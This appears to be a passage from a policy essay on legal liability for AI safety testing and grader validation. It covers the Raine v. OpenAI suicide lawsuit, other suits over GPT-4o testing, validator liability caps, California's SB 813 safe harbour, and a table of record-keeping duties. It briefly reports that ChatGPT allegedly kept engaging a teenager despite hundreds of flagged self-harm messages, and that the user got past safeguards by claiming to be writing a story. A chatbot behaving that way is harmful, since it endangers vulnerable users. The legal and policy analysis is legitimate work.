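In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Part of *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns monitoring while ChatGPT was in use. According to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, the company's systems allegedly flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence. If so, better validation of the classifier wouldn't have helped much, because it had already detected the danger and the conversations continued.

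The complaint also challenges the validity of the tests behind the release of GPT-4o. It alleges that the model got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but scored 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it on longer conversations. Even if a grader scores every single-prompt response correctly, the test doesn't measure how the model behaves in a conversation that lasts for months.

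OpenAI disputes responsibility. According to Orlins, the company responded that Raine broke its terms of use, was under 18 and using ChatGPT without parental consent, and got around its safeguards by saying he was building a character for a story. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

Other families allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to a single week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* counted at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026. A rushed schedule could be strong evidence of carelessness, but the families would still have to show that proper testing would have prevented the harm. In the fraud case, the victims could show this fairly easily if the limit was binding,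 because a correct score would have stopped the release. If the developer's leadership could have released the chatbot anyway, the developer could argue that the wrong score made no difference.

Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated but separate cases against OpenAI in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida, which had sued in June, has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports.

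In the broadest case, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they allege that the companies can't prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm and are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with computer systems. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the complaint also cites California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI.

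The nonprofits are asking for a court order to prevent future harm, so their case doesn't depend on tracing a particular injury to a particular wrong verdict. If the case reaches the stage where the companies must hand over internal documents, grader error rates could become evidence of how well the companies can tell which models are safe.

### How much liability validators should face

The threat of a lawsuit gives validators a reason to be careful, but too much liability could drive them out of the market. Suppose a validator charges $150,000 per audit, and in one audit in 100 it carelessly misses a fault that leads to a $50 million judgment. Its expected cost is $500,000 per audit, more than three times the fee. If liability is capped at ten times the fee, the expected cost falls to $15,000, which the validator could cover by raising its price or buying insurance.

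Liability does sometimes drive companies out of a market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three US manufacturers to withdraw. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault.

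AI validators could face the same mismatch, since they earn a single fee for an approval that can affect millions of users if it is wrong. Insurance has limits too. According to Athrappully, the San Francisco complaint cites an Anthropic securities filing that warns the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

California courts already limit some of this risk. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's supreme court held that financial auditors generally owe a duty of care only to their clients, although people an auditor intends to influence can sue over careless misstatements. The 300 fraud victims lost money and never saw the validator's report, so they would probably struggle to sue the validator. Courts can be more willing to allow a suit when someone is physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a shopper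 sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal.

A reasonable compromise would be to make validators liable for carelessness up to a multiple of their fee and require them to insure that amount. The cap should not apply if they hide a finding or claim to have done checks they didn't do. Victims would depend on the developer for any damages above the cap, which fits the rule that the developer pays first.

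### Safe harbours for audited developers

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, such as passing an audit. The first version of SB 813, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have created one for AI models certified by a private organisation designated by the attorney general. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except those involving intentional misconduct.

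Supporters, including a group of academics, thought that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency and that legal clarity would encourage companies to take part. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, also hoped to become a certifier.

In its analysis, the committee warned that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks, and that competing certifiers would be tempted to lower their standards to attract clients. The protection also extended to companies that used a certified model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies didn't need immunity because they could already show a court that they had met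 good standards.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, which contrary evidence could overcome, that a certified developer had taken due care. The provisions listed in the Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis include no rule on audits in court. The final law has the "relevant, but not conclusive" rule.

If the validator had certified the chatbot along with its March judge, the original version could have defeated the victims' claims completely, assuming that a court counted stolen savings as property damage. Under the presumption, the victims could have used the judge's version history to show that the developer hadn't taken due care. The final rule requires less of them because it doesn't shift the burden to them. It is the best of the three for graders, since an audit's value depends on details such as versions, samples and error rates that a legislature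 can't judge in advance. It gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but a state that wants more audits can require them, as Illinois has done.

### Duties and the records that prove them

A court or an investigator can divide responsibility only if each party has kept records. In the fraud case, the supplier's update log and the validator's March report would together show that the validation was out of date. But if the evaluation team's run log lists only the judge model's name, nobody could be sure which version scored prompt 212.

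| Party | Duty | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Offer fixed versions of the judge and warn customers before changing or withdrawing one | Dated version log and copies of the notices |
| Rubric author | Define every score, including for a response that warns and then complies | Dated drafts, with the reason for each change |
| Evaluation team | Confirm the judge's version and rescore stored responses with known labels at the start and end of each run | Run log with the exact version, and the scores for the stored responses |
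| Validator | Relabel a sample blind, state which version the approval covers, and follow up any sign of a change | Signed report, sampling plan, original labels and correspondence about problems |
| Signatory | Read some raw outputs, check that the validation covers the judge actually used, and give reasons for the decision | Dated decision note that lists the outputs read and the versions checked |
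| Regulator | Validate any grader it requires, publish the error rates and respond to reports of faults | Published validation report, and a log of fault reports and replies |
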